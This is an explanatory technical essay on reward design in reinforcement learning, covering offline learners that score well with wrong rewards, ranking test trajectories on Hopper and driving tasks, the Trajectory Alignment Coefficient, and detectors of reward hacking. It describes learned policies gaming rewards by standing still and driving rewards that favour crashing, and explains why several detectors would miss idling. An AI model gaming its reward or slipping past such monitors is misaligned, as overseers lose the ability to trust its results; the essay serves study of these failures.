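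Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithms combined with a bias in the data. An offline learner can't test new actions, so many algorithms assign low values to anything missing from the recordings. With zero rewards and γ at 0.99, ATAC's value estimates can fall as low as −200, while a policy that stays within the recordings is worth 0. The learner therefore favors actions that keep it in familiar states for a long time, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves almost as if it were constrained to stay within the data.

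The data are biased in that longer recordings usually show better behaviour. On medium Hopper recordings, the score is almost proportional to the length, because a hopper that falls early scores little. A pessimistic learner that favours long recordings therefore finds the good ones. Behaviour cloning copies each action regardless of where it leads, and on random recordings it kept the hopper up for only 93 steps.

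A hopper can stay up without hopping. On medium-replay recordings with a negated reward, a related algorithm called PSPI kept the hopper up for all 1,000 steps in every run and scored 31.0 each time. That score is close to a third of expert performance, which Kostrikov and colleagues equate with 1,000 points, so the hopper was probably standing still. ATAC probably scored 30.5 on random recordings for the same reason. Its scores above 90 on medium recordings require hopping, which it could copy from the recorded robots.

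### The effect of deleting the falls

When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they also deleted the last step of each recording that ended in a fall. With that step included, a learner given zero rewards would have learned that falling was worth 0, the same as standing, and one given negated rewards might have assigned falling a higher value than standing. Without it, the recording stops just before the fall, and the learner treats what comes next as unknown and therefore bad.

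To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained with a version that kept the true reward but deleted the falls. On random Hopper recordings, ATAC's score rose from 5.6 to 18.8 and the hopper stayed up for 567 steps instead of 79. Much of the apparent benefit of the wrong rewards on that dataset therefore came from deleting the falls.

In the same comparison, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) scored 81.4 on medium Walker2d recordings with the true reward and 2.0 with zeros. But it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted, so its low score with zeros doesn't show that this dataset needs an informative reward. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL becomes unstable without the end-of-episode signals.

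### A score for the bias in a dataset

Li and colleagues propose to measure how much a dataset gives away with

bias = J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards. The score is 1 if the worst of these policies earns nothing and grows without limit as it approaches the best possible return.

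On the rescaled Hopper scores, with 100 as the best possible, ATAC gives a bias of about 12 for the medium recordings, 1.9 for medium-replay and 1.2 for random. The measure shows that the varied medium-replay recordings reveal less about how to score well than the medium ones do. But it depends heavily on the algorithm. CQL's worst score on the medium recordings was 36.9, which gives a bias of only 1.6. The measure also uses the true return, so a policy that merely stands can raise it. Anyone reporting the bias should name the algorithm and include the idle score.

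### Separating termination from selection

A learner can do well without an informative reward because falls end the episode, or because someone selected recordings that already show good behaviour. Four of the experiments help to separate the two causes:

| Experiment | Do falls end the episode? | Does the data show good movement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostrikov and colleagues, constant reward on Hopper | yes | no data used | about 1,000 points |
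| Li and colleagues, zero reward, random Hopper recordings | yes | hardly any | 714 steps upright, up from 22 |
| Shin and colleagues, zero reward, medium HalfCheetah recordings | no | yes | 95% of the score with the true reward |
| Shin and colleagues, zero reward, random HalfCheetah recordings | no | no | −48, worse than a motionless cheetah |

Either cause is enough to raise the score, and when both were absent the learner failed to learn the task. The two causes need different remedies. Making all episodes the same length stops falls from revealing the task, but it would not have changed the results on HalfCheetah, whose episodes already have a fixed length. HalfCheetah needs recordings of many kinds of behaviour, so that copying them is not enough to score well.

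On Hopper the causes overlap, because falls make the bad recordings shorter than the good ones. Experimenters can also create such a difference in length, by accident or on purpose. For a set of robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues ended each recording when the arm succeeded and marked the last state as final, so that a pessimistic learner would treat success as lasting forever. They acknowledge that the original tasks, in which every recording has the same length, don't generally have this bias.

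### Using the result to judge an algorithm

If a learner scores well with a wrong reward, the benchmark can't test, with that data and those settings, whether a learner has inferred the right reward. On medium Hopper recordings, ATAC scored 94.0 with every reward set to zero and 84.8 with the true reward. A new method for learning rewards could score 90 there without having learned anything useful. On medium-replay recordings, the best wrong reward gave 77.2 and the true reward 101.5, which leaves some room for a better reward to raise the score.

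The same result doesn't prove that the algorithm ignores rewards. ATAC benefited from the true reward on the medium-replay recordings, though it didn't need it on the medium ones. The result also doesn't prove that the algorithm will perform well with a wrong reward elsewhere. On medium HalfCheetah recordings, CQL scored 57.2 with the true reward and about 43 with each of the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that pessimism could make offline learning safer, because a learner that stays close to safe recordings will mostly avoid dangerous states. But they caution that if the recordings favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the right reward may not correct it.

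One algorithm's low score under a wrong reward doesn't show that the benchmark is sound, because another algorithm may pick up information about the task that the first one missed. A researcher should try several algorithms and use the highest score as the baseline. For learners that practise in the simulator, the constant rewards should include both 1 and −1. Random rewards between 0 and 1 can't replace them, because they average 0.5 a step and so act as an alive bonus whenever a fall ends the episode.

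## Checking a reward before training by ranking test trajectories

The uninformative-reward test requires at least one full training run, but a designer can find some faults with pencil and paper. The designer writes down a few trajectories, which are descriptions of what the robot might do in an episode, ranks them from best to worst, and then calculates the return of each. If a worse trajectory has a higher return than a better one, the reward contradicts the designer's ranking. The designer should rank the trajectories before calculating their returns, because it is easy to find reasons for an order after seeing the scores.

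### Four ways to spend an episode on Hopper

Hopper is a good example because its reward is simple. At each step, the Farama Foundation's version by default gives 1 point if the robot is healthy, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a control cost of at most 0.003 points. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, so each metre is worth 125 points and a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts 8 seconds. The table ignores the control cost and the 1-point bonus that a robot misses on the step when it falls.

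| Trajectory | Steps | Distance | Return | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops slowly (0.2 m/s) for the whole episode | 1,000 | 1.6 m | 1,200 | 120 |
| Stands still for the whole episode | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hops fast (2 m/s) and falls at step 300 | 300 | 4.8 m | 900 | 285 |
| Dives forward (2 m/s) and falls at step 50 | 50 | 0.8 m | 150 | 118 |

A designer who wants the robot to cover ground would object to this ranking, because the fast hopper travels three times as far as the slow one but scores less than a robot that goes nowhere. A designer whose robot would break in a fall might accept it. The scores show that the reward suits only the second designer's goal, but they can't establish which goal is right.

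The fast hopper loses to the standing robot by a small margin. A robot moving at speed v earns 1 + v points a step, so it ties with standing after n steps, where

n(1 + v) = 1,000

At 2 metres per second, n is 333.3. The hopper would have beaten the standing robot if it had stayed up for 34 more steps, or about a quarter of a second. It would have had to last 400 steps to tie with the slow hopper.

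The discounted returns give a different order, with the fast hopper first by a wide margin and standing last, below the dive. As with the break-even condition for Humanoid, the learner's objective and the published score can favour different behaviour, so a designer should check the ranking under both.

### Solving for the bonus

Suppose the designer ranks the fast hopper first, then the slow hopper, the standing robot and the dive. With an alive bonus of b, each comparison of undiscounted returns sets a limit on b:

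- The fast hopper beats the slow one if 300(b + 2) > 1,000(b + 0.2), so b must be below 0.57.
- The slow hopper always beats the standing robot, because it earns the same bonus and also moves.
- The standing robot beats the dive if 1,000b > 50(b + 2), so b must be above 0.105.

A bonus of 0.5 satisfies all three conditions and gives returns of 750, 700, 500 and 125. The designer still has to find out whether a robot can learn to hop with this bonus. For Reda and colleagues' two-legged walker, the size of the bonus determined whether the learner found a gait at all, and comparing finished behaviours could not have predicted this.

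### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

The method comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which includes it among eight checks for faulty rewards. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of time step, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. All their evidence is from driving, and they did not test any locomotion reward.

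"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a trajectory in which a car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which both returns could be calculated gave the crash the higher return.

This fault is the reverse of Humanoid's, where staying put earns too much reward. The same comparison can reveal either fault, as long as the designer includes an idle trajectory.

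Knox and colleagues calculated the returns without discounting, which they defend as the correct way to state a task that ends. But nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training, and discounting could change how the trajectories rank, as it does on Hopper. Their count therefore doesn't show how many of the learners had an incentive to crash.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The two driving rewards that passed this comparison failed a stricter one, which adds a trajectory in which the car arrives safely. Staying parked is a certain outcome, while driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which the gamble and the certain outcome have the same expected return:

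G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a trajectory. Suppose a safe trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0 and a crash loses 50. Then p is 5/6, so a car that crashes on one trip in six scores as well as a parked one. Knox and colleagues convert p into the distance driven per collision:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The 0.5 is there because the crash happens halfway. For trips of 10 kilometres, this reward accepts a collision every 55 kilometres.

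Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could pass while crashing 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply.

The same calculation works for a walking robot if standing gives a guaranteed return and trying to walk ends in either finishing the episode or falling halfway through. The table gives the share of episodes a robot that tries to walk must finish to match the return from standing, ignoring costs.

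| Forward speed | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 33% | 78% |
| 1 m/s | 0% | 60% |
| 2 m/s | beats standing even if it always falls | 33% |
| 4 m/s | beats standing even if it always falls | 0% |

A designer can judge these percentages without knowing anything about the algorithm. For example, a Humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second but falls halfway through every other episode scores less on average than one that stands still. A designer who prefers the unsteady walker should reduce the bonus or increase the speed weight.

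### Strict rewards and learners that refuse to move

A reward with a realistic penalty for crashing may teach a policy that drives badly not to drive. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest two ways to avoid the problem. The designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

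Work on locomotion gives some support to both. HuMBLE's humanoids coped with a large survival constant, but they could already walk. Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus only during training. In each case, the designers kept the definition of the task separate from the help they gave the learner.

Ranking can also help explain a failure after training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an observed trajectory, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If a trained hopper stands still, the designer can replace the standing with hopping at 0.2 metres per second, which raises the return from 1,000 to 1,200. This form of hopping therefore earns more than standing, and the learner failed to find it. If the change lowers the return, the reward itself encourages the unwanted behaviour.

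### Measuring agreement with a ranking

With many trajectories, a designer may want a single number for how well a reward matches the ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It takes every pair that a person has ranked and checks whether the returns put the two trajectories in the same order:

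coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in reverse order. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs.

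Four hoppers make six pairs. For the designer who ranks them fast, slow, standing, dive, the coefficient changes with the alive bonus as follows:

| Bonus | Fast | Slow | Standing | Dive | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 700 | 500 | 125 | 1 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 150 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 350 | 0.33 |

The coefficient counts reversals but ignores their size. It is the same in the last two rows, although the fast hopper trails the standing robot by 100 points with a bonus of 1 and by 2,900 with a bonus of 5. It also treats every reversal as equally serious. In a driving example by Muslimani and colleagues, the reward reverses only one of six pairs, ranking a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. The coefficient is fairly high, at 0.67, even though the reward encourages dangerous driving.

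For episodes that never end, adding a constant to the reward on every step provably leaves the coefficient unchanged. As the table shows, this doesn't hold in Hopper, where falls end episodes early.

If the robot keeps moving in every test trajectory, the coefficient can't show that standing still scores too well. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of trajectories. They generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards, so their version of the check needs some training. In their small test world, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

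### Whether the number helps designers

That test world was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid in which an agent has to find food and water. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other.

| Information given | Successful choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
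|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The gain is large, but the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure, the time the agent spent without hunger, not from a person. The experimenters used the same measure to judge the trained agents, so participants with the coefficient had a summary of the standard used to judge their choices. A human expert's ranking would be less consistent, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce one.

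A later study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgements and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The human judgements came from one of the experimenters, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Agents trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20% when they had not.

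The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient also made only slightly fewer changes to the weights, averaging 44 compared with 50 for the others.

### A learned reward that scored close to standing on Hopper

To avoid this manual work, Muslimani, Du and colleagues trained neural networks to produce rewards that maximize a smoothed form of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC. For each pair of trajectories, it computes

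y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if a person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in returns. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a pair that the network gets badly wrong, perhaps because the person made a mistake, has little influence on further training.

A test of Soft-TAC on Hopper used ratings from six or seven people, converted to about 5,700 pairs per person. Policies trained on the rewards learned with Soft-TAC averaged 1,011 points on the true reward, compared with 991 for cross-entropy, the usual training method, and 2,540 for training directly on the true reward.

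Both learned rewards therefore produced scores close to 1,000, the return for standing still. A hopper that moved at 2 metres per second and fell after 337 steps would also score 1,011, so the average doesn't prove that the robots stood still. But a constant positive reward was enough to reach about 1,000 points in Kostrikov and colleagues' test. A score of 1,011 is therefore weak evidence that the networks had learned what people meant by hopping.

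This test concerns learning a reward from rankings, so it doesn't show whether the coefficient would help someone set Hopper's weights by hand. The closest evidence on that question comes from the user studies in the grid world and on Lunar Lander.

### Detecting exploits during training

Ranking can only catch behaviours that the designer thinks to write down. An automatic detector could in principle find others by monitoring the learner. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tried them on 15 tasks, including HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. They report that 78.4% of flagged episodes contained an exploit (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7% of exploits (recall).

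The paper's January 2026 revision has a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, so anyone citing the detectors should give the version. The details below are from the original July 2025 version.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, agreed closely with one another, and found exploits in 459 (21.3%). At the reported rates, the detectors would catch about 375 of these exploits, miss 84 and raise 103 false alarms. Each of the other 13,091 episodes counted as an exploit if at least three detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the experts' labels.

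It is unclear whether the experts treated idling as an exploit. The paper's six categories don't mention a robot that stands still. The nearest example is a program that pauses Tetris to avoid losing, which is a survival exploit in a different setting. The experts found exploits in 16.2% of the labelled MuJoCo episodes, but the paper doesn't describe those exploits or report the detectors' accuracy on the MuJoCo tasks separately.

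The detectors might also miss idling because of how they work. The one for "specification gaming" compares the reward with a separate measure of what the designer wants, and flags episodes in which the ratio between them is unusual. For the MuJoCo tasks, that measure was energy efficiency, but the paper gives no formula for it. If it means using little energy, a motionless robot scores extremely well and the detector would probably miss it. If it means distance travelled per unit of energy, a motionless robot scores zero and the detector could catch it.

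Another detector looks for a drop in the correlation between the reward and the true objective over 50 steps. This is unreliable for a robot that stands still, because its reward is almost the same on every step and a correlation with a constant is undefined. A third detector flags scores far outside the usual range, but a robot standing still on Hopper scores 1,000 points, which is not unusual.

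Fifteen tasks, five algorithms and 10 random seeds make 750 training runs, so the dataset has only about 20 episodes per run. But according to the paper, exploits usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800. Both can be true only if the experimenters kept a small sample of each run or left out many combinations of task, algorithm and seed.

A simpler way to detect a survival exploit is to divide the alive bonus by the total return, using the logged reward terms. On Hopper, the bonus makes up all of the standing robot's return, 83% of the slow hopper's and 33% of the fast hopper's. If the share stays near 100% while episodes reach the time limit, the robot is surviving without going anywhere. Early in training, this may be a normal stage before the robot learns a gait, so the designer should check how long it lasts before stopping the run.
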